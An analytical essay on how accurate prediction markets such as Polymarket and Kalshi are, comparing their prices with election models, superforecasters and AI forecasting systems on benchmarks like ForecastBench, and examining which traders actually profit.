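Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied about 2,500 contracts over the last five weeks of the campaign, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* Daily price changes on Polymarket barely correlated with those on Kalshi or PredictIt, even for the same outcome. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended to reverse the next. The inefficiency grew in the final two weeks, when the most information was available. Clinton concluded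 that traders were often reacting to each other instead of to political news.

A Kalshi spokesman replied that the right test is calibration, on which the exchange is "almost perfectly accurate", but someone who forecasts a 33% chance of rain in New York every day would also pass that test. A better reply is that prices can be noisy from day to day and still be good forecasts. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi and Polymarket tracked each other closely, with Polymarket's price for Trump about 2.4 points higher on average. If random noise moves a price by three points in a typical day, it adds only 0.03², or 0.0009, to the expected Brier score. A steady forecaster could beat the price by that much without knowing anything the traders don't, but trading costs would probably cancel any profit.

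### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, as the prices had suggested. In *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*, Boniello (2026) quotes a post by Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announcing that market favourites had won 479 of the first 487 races. Nate Silver replied that the traders had followed polls and models, and that the better models "were more confident about the outcome than the markets".

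Mansour's figure can't settle the argument, because most congressional seats are safe for one party and easy to predict. It also leaves out the prices. If the favourites traded at an average of 98 cents, they won about as often as their prices implied. At an average of 90 cents, they would have been far too cheap, and a forecaster who picked the same winners with more confidence would have beaten the market comfortably.

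Mansour had been more careful in August, after a candidate at 95% on Kalshi lost a Wisconsin primary. He said the price had still given the underdog a one-in-20 chance (Fortune, 2026). He was right, although a miss at 95% is stronger evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than a hit at 60%. Someone who had put the favourite at 80% gave the actual result four times the probability that the market did. A reader who had trusted the two equally would now favour the more cautious forecaster by 4 to 1. However, critics picked this race because it was a surprise, and with hundreds of contracts on offer, some 95% favourites are bound to lose.

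Two poll-based models were ahead of the markets on control of Congress. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final chances of a Democratic majority. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, one of the competitors.

| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
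| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

Morris reports that his model beat Kalshi on both chambers on all 95 days from the start of August. Democrats won both, so the forecast that gave them the higher probability was better every day, and the 95 days amount to very few independent tests. The widest Senate gap was between Silver Bulletin and Kalshi, and by Alexander's calculation it would move a reader with no initial preference from 50% to only 52% in Silver's favour.

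The markets finished third and fourth in both columns, behind two models and ahead of every other model that Morris tracked. To beat the markets, a reader in October would have had to know which two models to trust. The Economist had scored better than FiveThirtyEight in the presidential states in 2024, but its even odds on the Senate in 2026 were much worse than either market's price.

Individual races give a larger sample. *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) describes the newspaper's analysis of forecasts for these races from 90 days before the election onwards. Morris's model had the best score over the whole period, but the markets beat it in the final days. Morris competes with the markets and had reason to play down that result, so his report of it is fairly credible.

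Superforecasters did better against Polymarket on the last day. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two on 16 Senate races as of 2 November, the day before the vote. The company published it before Alaska finished counting, so it gives two results. The superforecasters scored 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101 if the Democrat Mary Peltola won there, and 0.108 against 0.130 if the Republican Dan Sullivan did.

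This is one of the few direct tests of superforecasters against a public exchange at a very short horizon, but the result depends heavily on Iowa. The superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance, while Polymarket's price was 43%. Turek won, and on the 0 to 1 scale his win accounts for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' total lead in the first scenario. If he had lost, the lead would have fallen from 0.015 to about 0.004 on that scale, and Polymarket would have come out ahead if the company used the 0 to 2 scale.

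Their other large gains came from greater confidence in Democrats who won, at 85% against 74% in Ohio and 84% against 75% in Michigan. Leaning towards Democrats helps in many races at once in a good Democratic year. In 2022, too, the forecasters did well by being less optimistic about Republicans than the markets were, and in 2024 the markets did well by being more optimistic about Trump. The dozens of results from one election night may therefore provide only one clear test of who judged the national mood better. Forecasters also can't expect to win by always leaning towards Democrats. Crane and Strumpf cite work by Zitzewitz, who studied market returns from 1880 to 2025 and found no sign that candidates of the left or right were consistently overpriced.

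### Horizon, opponent and market size

In most of these cases, the gap between forecasters and prices narrows as the event approaches. In the Kansas Senate race, it nearly closed within a week. On 26 October the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Adam Hamilton, a 52% chance, while Polymarket's price was 38%. A week later they gave him 55% and the price was 53%. A trader who followed them on the first date could have sold at a profit before the vote, but one who waited the week would have had only a two-point gap to trade on. Good Judgment chose this example after the result, so it can't show how often prices move towards the superforecasters.

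Results also depend on the kind of forecaster. Economists who give Bloomberg a single number, and analysts who prefer a low forecast, aren't competing to state accurate probabilities. Traders can read what both groups publish and correct for their habits. They can do the same with election models, so a model that still beats the price is outperforming traders who have already seen its forecast. Superforecasters do try to state accurate probabilities, and they have the best record against public exchanges, though almost all the evidence for that record comes from their own company.

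Market size is a less reliable guide. The earnings contracts were nearly as small as the House markets where FiveThirtyEight beat the prices, yet their prices were still more accurate than the analysts. On interest rates, the superforecasters reported a lead over futures markets that are far larger than any prediction exchange. A small market seems to help a forecaster mainly when good public information exists but few traders have used it, as with the House model in 2024.

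Many election markets are small. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 contracts on the 2026 congressional races in August, and 87% of them held less than $10,000. But money tends to arrive late. On Kalshi in 2024, 63% of the money staked since election contracts opened a month earlier came in the last five days of the campaign. A price that few people have checked three weeks before a vote may be checked by many more by the final weekend.

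## Can people or AI systems improve on a price they have been shown?

Superforecasters and election modellers can look up a market's price before they publish a forecast, and few of the matched comparisons record whether they did. ForecastBench, an ongoing test for AI systems and people, removes that uncertainty by showing the price next to the question. Anyone can do nearly as well as the market by copying the price, so forecasters have to improve on it to show skill of their own.

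The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the two kinds of question in the test. Dataset questions are about data series such as share prices. Market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, although Metaculus is a prediction poll rather than a market.

The institute collects each set of questions ten days before forecasts are due, and forecasters see the price from the collection day. On market questions, it scores them against the price on the due date by subtracting the market's Brier score from theirs. The newer price is harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions and found Brier scores of 0.077 for the newer and 0.084 for the older, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. Ten days of news improved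 the price's score by 0.007, nearly as much as a nine-point edge would.

Many ForecastBench questions stay open far longer than a month. Of the 90 market questions in the set that people answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. So although ForecastBench is a good test of whether forecasters can improve on a price, it is a poor guide to the last few weeks before an event.

### Has anyone beaten the price?

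Dominus tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. After a correction for running so many tests at once, 442 had done worse than the market and none had done better. Two had a clear lead before the correction:

| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval | Uncorrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 | 0.004 |
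| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 | 0.017 |

Cassi, an AI system from a company of the same name, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The superforecaster figure comes from 39 people who forecast once, in July 2024. On the 57 questions that have resolved, their median forecast scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. This 17% lead is similar to the 15% to 19% that Karvetski reported against Polymarket on interest rates.

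Dominus argues that these two results do not need the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi. The institute drew attention to Cassi in July 2026 because it had already overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus then tested it on largely the same results. The superforecasters' lead is therefore probably more trustworthy, even though its p-value is larger.

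The count of 442 slightly overstates how badly the other forecasters did. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, but the scores compare them with the newer price. Someone who copied the price they were shown would trail the newer price by 0.008 on average, and over enough questions would count as significantly worse. Many entries are also the institute's own runs of standard models with simple prompts, so the total is weak evidence about the best systems.

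### How well would a copier do?

The ForecastBench leaderboard converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. For market questions, it first takes the market's average Brier score over the whole pool, which was 0.0769 in August, and adds the difference between the forecaster's score and the market's. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score is therefore 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

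Dominus used the same formula to calculate the score a forecaster would get by copying a price. Copying the price printed in the question would score 70.9, which is the baseline for a forecaster who adds nothing to it. Copying the price on the due date would score 72.3, but the question did not show that price.

| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Institute's standard models, without the price | 51.5 |
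| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The printed price, copied | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Seeing the price raised the standard models' scores by about 16 points. Their adjustments to the price made it worse on average, so they would have scored higher still by repeating it unchanged.

Of the 273 entries on the August leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the printed price. A program that copied the price without reading the question would have ranked about 70th on market questions. It would also have looked far more skilful than a model that forecast without the price and scored slightly lower.

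Some highly ranked entries stay close to the market. In one anonymous top-30 entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. That alone doesn't prove copying, because half of all market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market. Outside teams also don't publish their prompts, so nobody can tell from the forecasts how the teams made them.

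The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their lead over the market therefore shows that people can improve on a price they have seen, but it doesn't show that they would have beaten the market without seeing it.

The index is hard to compare across dates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters an index of 80.3 on market questions in April 2026 and the nearest AI system 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the market's average error rose as new questions resolved, which lowers every forecaster's index.

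### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. It compared overall scores, which average the scores on market and dataset questions. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

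These tests did not detect a difference between the two groups, but that doesn't show they are equally good. On market questions, Cassi's Brier score is 0.005 better than the superforecasters', a lead much smaller than the uncertainty in either result. The two also answered different questions two years apart, so the comparison relies on how far each was ahead of the market at the time. The institute says this extrapolation becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

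Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a fixed sample of people from 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company's forecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The paper also points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered with little more than a sports database. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its point about the sample is sound. A fair test would let superforecasters work as they did in the Good Judgment Project.

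The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison as evidence that AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters.

Good Judgment also objects that the models may be copying market prices. It notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices shown in its questions, and that the institute had not examined whether the newer leading models forecast independently. A model that mostly repeats prices could match superforecasters whenever the market does, but it would be no use on a question without a market.

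*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from Vaticinus Research, suggests that most models add very little to a price. Vaticinus fitted a statistical model to prices alone, then measured how much its log loss fell when a forecast was added. For AI models, the improvement averaged about 0.001 over 25 ForecastBench rounds and did not grow with newer models. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, but that comes from a single round with 56 market questions. Vaticinus builds forecasting systems itself, so the result is tentative until others check it. It also found a slightly larger improvement from outside teams' systems that do their own research, which fits Cassi's position at the top.

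The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched the market. The system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its forecast of the April 2026 meeting. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who put the probability of the September 2025 rate cut at 100% beforehand, while the market was in the low 90s. Their Brier score on that forecast was better than the market's by less than 0.01.

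Two Metaculus contests compare AI systems with people, but neither contest compares them with a market. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup in late August. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, a statistically negligible difference (p = 0.935).

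### What research adds to the price

The standard models on ForecastBench cannot search for news, so their failure to improve on a price is unsurprising. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), who work at a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, tested a system that can. Ten copies of a language model search for news independently, and each produces a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, the system then extremizes the result with an exponent of about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%.

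On the market questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, Alur and colleagues tested the effects of searching and of seeing the price separately:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model, no search or price | 0.116 |
| Language model, shown the price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search, shown the price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model's forecasts were less accurate than the price it was shown, as were those of the institute's models. With search, its forecasts were considerably more accurate than the price and came close to the superforecasters' score of 0.074 on the same questions. (Alur and colleagues score 76 questions and Dominus scores 57, so their figures for the superforecasters and the market differ.) Averaging the system's forecast with the price again did not improve accuracy further.

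The system made these forecasts after many of the events had happened, so it could have found the answers. Alur and colleagues blocked recent articles and estimated that about 1.65% of search results still contained later information. Removing every response their checks flagged hardly changed the system's score on the wider benchmark.

Other searches can leak far more. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) reran searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, asking for pages published before the event. The results nearly stated the answer to between 43% and 92% of the questions, depending on the search service. A model that forecast from the leakiest results scored 0.080, far better than it did with results saved before the event. An impressive score on past questions therefore means little unless the researchers checked for leaks as carefully as Alur and colleagues did.

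In their second test, Alur and colleagues compared the system with a market that was harder to beat. The test covered 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology from a popular exchange, all of which had trading volumes of at least 5,000 contracts and resolved in April or May 2025. The system forecast each one on five dates before it resolved. Over the resulting 1,610 forecasts, the system scored 0.126 without seeing the price, and the market scored 0.111.

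A weighted average of the AI forecast and the price scored 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast. A plain average would have scored about 0.107. Adding the AI forecast therefore improved on the price, even though the AI forecast alone was clearly less accurate. The size of the weighted average's gain implies that the AI system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 between traders' beliefs and prices in the experiment by Dana and colleagues.

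Choosing the weight on the same set of contracts makes little difference, since the plain average does nearly as well. A bigger uncertainty is that five forecasts on one contract share an outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. Some leaked information may also remain.

A smaller live test avoids the leaks. In August 2025 the system forecast open contracts every night for a week without seeing their prices. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, at most 11 days after the forecast, it scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. Alur and colleagues accept that this sample is too small to distinguish the two. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always saying 50%, which shows how much it depends on news.

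### Can AI improve on prices in the last two weeks?

Tao and colleagues ran a more recent test with 150 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, selected in September 2026 and due to close within 14 days. They left out contracts priced below 10 cents or above 90 cents, where traders were already nearly certain of the outcome. Every two days they saved web search results for each question, and models later made forecasts from the saved pages with the market price hidden.

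On the 144 questions that had resolved, the scores at the last forecast before each event were:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

The average of the first four models that Tao and colleagues tested (all except GPT-6.1 Sol) was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination, so poor calibration does not explain why the models lost. Blending the models' forecasts with the price did not help, and even a blend that gave the market most of the weight was less accurate than the market alone.

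Tao and colleagues then showed one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the market's current quotes. Its disagreement with the market shrank by about half, and its Brier score went from 0.028 worse than the market's to 0.010 worse. Averaging its original forecasts with the market price would have achieved nearly as much, cutting the gap in Brier score to less than 0.014.

Most of the market's advantage came from information that the models didn't have. On contracts about sports results, which made up more than half the data, the models were within 0.004 of the market. They did much worse on subjects such as album sales. For one album, the articles in the saved search results were out of date and projected first-week sales of at most 46,000. Traders priced a figure above 50,000 at 99 cents, and the album sold 61,000. Someone following sales data could have predicted this.

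Sometimes the models had the right fact but misjudged it. One contract was on whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models had the information that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them put the chance between 43% and 60%. The market put it at 6%. Another model reviewed the models' large losses and attributed nearly three times as much of them to missing information as to such misjudgments.

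This test used a simple set-up in which models could not run their own searches, so a system like Cassi or the AIA Forecaster might do better. But the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve a short-horizon price by asking a general-purpose model to read the news. The models' forecasts also did not become more accurate as the event approached, even though they received fresh search results every two days.

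A much larger comparison is more favourable to AI. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, matched 94,453 forecasts by 18 models with Kalshi and Polymarket prices from the same time. Three models had a better score than the price:

| Model | Lead over the price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0076 | 0.0014 to 0.0136 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0039 | 0.0008 to 0.0073 |
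| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0033 | 0.0003 to 0.0067 |

If none of the 18 models had an edge, chance would produce about 0.5 results like these on average, so three is promising. But the intervals only just exclude zero, and models that answer overlapping sets of questions tend to be right or wrong together. Two versions of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the price. One of the paper's five authors works for Kalshi's research arm.

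These leads still suggest progress. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (October 2025), which introduced a benchmark built on live prediction markets, found the top models roughly level with a market baseline of 0.187. Less than a year later, Gu and colleagues found a few models slightly ahead of the market. It is less clear whether those models stay ahead in the last two weeks before a question resolves, because the figures combine questions with different amounts of time left.

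Specialist statistical models have a stronger result at short horizons, though on a narrow subject. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) covers 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations that resolved between January and May 2026. The combined forecast from FluSight, a group of disease models, beat the prices on every scoring rule, as did most of the individual models. The best blend of the combined forecast and the price gave the price no weight. All 16 markets come from one flu season, so they are far from independent. Even so, traders could have done better by copying a public forecast, as they could have in Kalshi's 2024 House markets.

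### AI systems with money to trade

Traders see the market price, so trading also tests whether an AI system can improve on it. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models received current prices every 15 to 45 minutes, could search the web and keep notes, and made their own decisions. Each could put at most 15% of its account into one market.

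All six lost money:

| Model | Return on Kalshi |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% |

The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket over the last four weeks of the test. They could trade any market on Polymarket, but on Kalshi they were limited to a fixed list of 29 series of markets. Better choices of market may explain part of the difference, but the models also made far fewer trades on Polymarket, and one made none. Newer models did better on average in a later trial, but it lasted three days and used simulated money.

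The models' losses on Kalshi are good evidence that they could not trade profitably by themselves in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about how accurate their probabilities were. The models made 2,916 trades in eight weeks and lost about $5 on each. A model that made no trades would have come first. But the models often sold before the outcome was known, and so paid the gap between bid and ask more than once. They could have lost money this way even if their forecasts were no worse than the prices.

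Gu and colleagues show exactly how accuracy and profit are related for one way of betting. Suppose a trader buys 2(*q* − *p*) contracts, where *q* is the forecast and *p* the price, or sells if this is negative. Whatever the outcome, the profit before costs is

(price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score) + (*q* − *p*)²

In the earlier example, the contract's price is 70 cents, the true probability is 80% and the forecast is 95%. The forecaster's expected score is 0.0125 worse than the price's, but the squared disagreement between the forecast and the price is 0.0625. The expected profit is therefore 0.0625 minus 0.0125, or 5 cents, on half a contract. Under this rule, a forecaster who is more accurate than the price always has a positive expected profit before costs.

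In simulations with past bid and ask prices, one version of GPT-5.5 earned 17% on the money it staked despite scoring worse than the market. The three models that scored better earned 27% to 39%. The simulations did not let a trader's own orders move the price, which is unrealistic for large bets in thin markets. Gu and colleagues also traded on Kalshi with real money for a month and describe the results as encouraging.

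A month is a short trial for a trading system. In *Prediction Arena*, the test version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after 25 days but finished down 20%. If the experiment had ended in early February, it would have appeared to show that an AI system could beat Kalshi.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the founder. A system could earn that much by finding many small mispricings and reinvesting its winnings, but without the account's records, outsiders cannot tell whether the money came from better forecasts, faster trading or a few lucky bets.

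## Who makes money by trading against the price?

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can calculate what each account has won or lost without relying on traders' own reports. Two teams did this in 2026, each for more than a million accounts. Both found that most accounts lose money, but they disagree about how much skill the winners have shown.

### How concentrated are the profits?

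Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion. In the paper's June version, the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. According to Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less*, the data run from November 2022 to March 2026 and include 2.4 million users, 69% of whom lost money. If the other 31% all made a profit, the top 1% of them would be about 7,400 accounts.

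Other reports of the same research give different figures. *You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket* (Edelstein, 2026) describes an April version in which the top 1% of traders took 84% of the gains and 70.8% of users lost money. *Predictably Unprofitable*, by three of the researchers (Investments & Wealth Review, August 2026), reports that about 40% of users made a profit and that the top 0.1% took roughly half of the gains. The way profit is calculated may explain part of the difference. The main measure in the paper's dataset, *Polymarket Users* (Grégoire, 2026), adds an account's cash to the market value of its open contracts. Other measures count only settled markets, or subtract half a cent per contract for the gap between bid and ask.

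Profits would be concentrated even if everyone picked sides at random, because a few accounts place most of the bets. In August, 1% of wallets held 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket, according to *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026). Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also point out that a wallet is not always a person. Someone who buys Yes in one wallet and No in another has a winning account and a losing account but gains nothing overall.

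Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly used limit orders, while unsuccessful ones mostly used market orders.

### How can a trader be right and still lose?

A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept, and stays open if nobody offers that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price available.

Suppose the best bid is 48 cents and the best ask is 52, so Polymarket displays 50%. A forecaster correctly puts the chance at 53%, a three-point edge. A market order for 100 contracts costs $52, and the contracts pay $53 on average, so the gap between bid and ask reduces the expected profit from $3 to $1. Polymarket's current fee for this order on an election contract is $1.25, so the forecaster loses 25 cents on average.

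Selling before the event makes the result worse. If the displayed price rises to 53% and the gap stays the same, a market order to sell gets 51 cents per contract. The forecaster was right about both the probability and the price rise, but still loses $3.50 per 100 contracts, including $2.50 in fees.

A limit order at 49 cents would avoid the fee and cost $4 less than the contracts are worth on average. But it may not be filled, and anyone who does sell at that price may know more than the forecaster. Suppose some sellers already know that the event won't happen, and the chance is still 53% when anyone else sells. If more than about 7.5% of sellers have that knowledge, the forecaster loses money on average, because each contract is then worth less than 0.925 × 53, or about 49 cents.

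Bartlett found evidence of this risk on Kalshi, where trades carried more information in "single-name" markets, which concern one person or company, than in broader ones. Makers still earned twice as much per contract in single-name markets because traders were too eager to buy Yes.

People can also lose by buying late. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study in which many ordinary traders picked the winning side more often than not but bought only after the price had adjusted. A personal essay on the paper by Akey and colleagues, also titled *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), reports that about one in five losing accounts was right about the direction but lost mainly through poor execution.

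The traders who lost money are probably worse forecasters than these figures suggest, because anyone who buys well-calibrated contracts at 85 cents will pick the winner about 85% of the time and still make no profit.

Using limit orders isn't enough to make money either. According to Investments & Wealth Review, both the traders who won the most and those who lost the most supplied quotes to others. A forecaster who switches from market orders to limit orders saves on costs but still has to choose good prices and cancel the orders when news arrives.

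### Can a test separate skill from luck?

In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (April 2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung tried to find the skilled accounts using $13.76 billion of Polymarket trades by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes their test in detail and criticises how people might use it.

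The test starts with an account's real trades and keeps the market, size, price and time of each one. A coin toss for each event then decides whether to leave the trades as they are or reverse them, so that every purchase becomes a sale and every sale a purchase. Reversing them turns a profit on the event into an equal loss. All trades on one event are reversed together because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" are effectively the same bet.

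The researchers compared each account with 10,000 imaginary traders who made the same bets but picked sides at random. They classed the account as skilled if fewer than 5% of these traders matched or beat its total profit.

Suppose an account stakes $10 at 50 cents on each of ten events and wins nine times. Picking sides at random does at least as well in 11 of 1,024 cases, or about 1%, so the account passes. With eight wins, the figure is 5.5% and the account fails. An account that makes $1,000 on one event and loses $10 on each of nine others is $910 ahead, but it also fails, because random picks would win the big bet, and so do at least as well, half the time.

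The researchers sorted the accounts as follows:

| Class | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

Skilled winners and market makers together took just over 30% of the gains, and "lucky" winners took the rest. "Lucky" only means that the account failed to show skill, so someone with a real edge who has made few bets, or one very large one, will often be put in that class. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge traders by their profits, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

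If every account picked sides at random and traded in enough events, about 5% would pass, so the 3.14% is not itself evidence of skill. The researchers found better evidence by classifying accounts on some events and then testing them on others they had held back. Of the accounts that passed the first time, 44% passed again, compared with the roughly 5% expected from luck alone. Even if every account with a real advantage passed both times, such accounts would have to make up about 41% of those that passed the first time to produce this result.

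Nechepurenko contrasts the 44% with about 10% in published studies of mutual-fund managers. That comparison probably overstates the traders' skill relative to the managers'. The researchers held back events at random, so both sets could include events from the same month, and a method that worked only in autumn 2024 could succeed in both. Studies of fund managers usually follow them from one period to the next. A trader who backed Republicans in many separate contests in 2024 might also succeed in both sets because of one correct judgement.

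A test that compares earlier results with later ones finds less persistence. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) studies sets of Polymarket contracts that ask whether the same event will happen by different dates. It splits each account's profit into a part from betting on whether the event happens and a part from betting on when. Of the accounts with statistically significant timing profits in the earlier half of the sets, 22.5% also had them in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. Among accounts with timing profits or losses in at least five sets, an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% had real timing skill. Almost no account showed real skill at predicting whether events would happen.

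Akey and colleagues are more cautious. They found that accounts' monthly results were modestly persistent, but warn that this may come from sample selection (which accounts remain in the data) rather than skill. Both papers can be right, because the 44% applies only to accounts that had already passed a demanding test, whereas a monthly profit may come from one large bet. A small group of skilled traders can exist even if one month's profit does little to predict the next month's.

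### What the flipping test cannot identify

Someone can pass the test without being a good forecaster. Nechepurenko points out that a bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeller, an arbitrageur and an official with secret information could all pass. Gómez-Cram's team pooled sports, politics and cryptocurrency, which make up about 90% of trading volume and reward very different abilities. Nechepurenko is developing a rival method for detecting leaked information, but the objection follows from the test itself, which measures only whether an account chose the profitable side.

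Market makers can pass the skill test without having any view of the event. If a trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 in one event after another, the simulated accounts with flipped trades buy at 51 and sell at 49, so the real account does far better. The researchers put obvious market makers in a separate category, but less systematic ones may remain among the skilled winners.

A dispute over a contract's wording can also make a sensible trader look unskilled. Traders staked $269 million on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. The price of Yes fell to almost zero because most of them thought an aircrew rescue operation did not count, but the contract resolved as Yes. The flipping test would count buyers of No as having picked the wrong side, although they had correctly followed public information about the operation.

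### Better forecasts, speed and other sources of profit

A trader whose probabilities are better than the market's can buy when the price is too low by more than the cost of trading, then wait for the outcome. This kind of profit is closest to beating the price as a forecaster. Théo, who used private polls to bet on Trump in 2024, may have made his money this way, but researchers can't see the reasons behind trades. *Whether Is Not When* found a lack of skill at predicting whether events happen, which suggests that such profits are hard to sustain.

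Traders who rely on speed need less judgement about the distant future. When news arrives, the quickest can buy at old prices before market makers withdraw their offers. The Jerusalem Post reports that the roughly 3% of traders whom Gómez-Cram's team classed as skilled tended to react first to new information. Being first can be expensive. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) cites a firm that spent more than $200,000 a year on data feeds, AI coding agents and servers. At a profit of one cent per contract, the firm would need to trade more than 20 million contracts a year to cover that.

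Others make money by posting orders and waiting for impatient traders to accept them, buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one. In the *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), the top 1% of addresses that post waiting orders account for 84.1% of the volume traded through such orders.

Quoting may also explain some of the timing profits in *Whether Is Not When*. Among accounts that traded in at least ten sets of contracts, 337 had significant timing profits. For 62% of their volume, these accounts had posted the order that was waiting to be filled, compared with 36% for other accounts. Their median volume was $120,000, compared with $30,000 for the others. Knowing what they had bought would not have helped anyone make a better forecast than the current price.

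Arbitrage between exchanges requires no forecast. Suppose Yes costs 46 cents on Polymarket and No costs 49 cents on Kalshi. Buying both costs 95 cents and returns $1 whatever happens, provided the two exchanges settle the question the same way. Polymarket's current election fee would take about 1.2 cents and Kalshi's 2022 formula about 1.7 cents, leaving roughly two cents. If No cost 51 cents, fees would take the whole gain.

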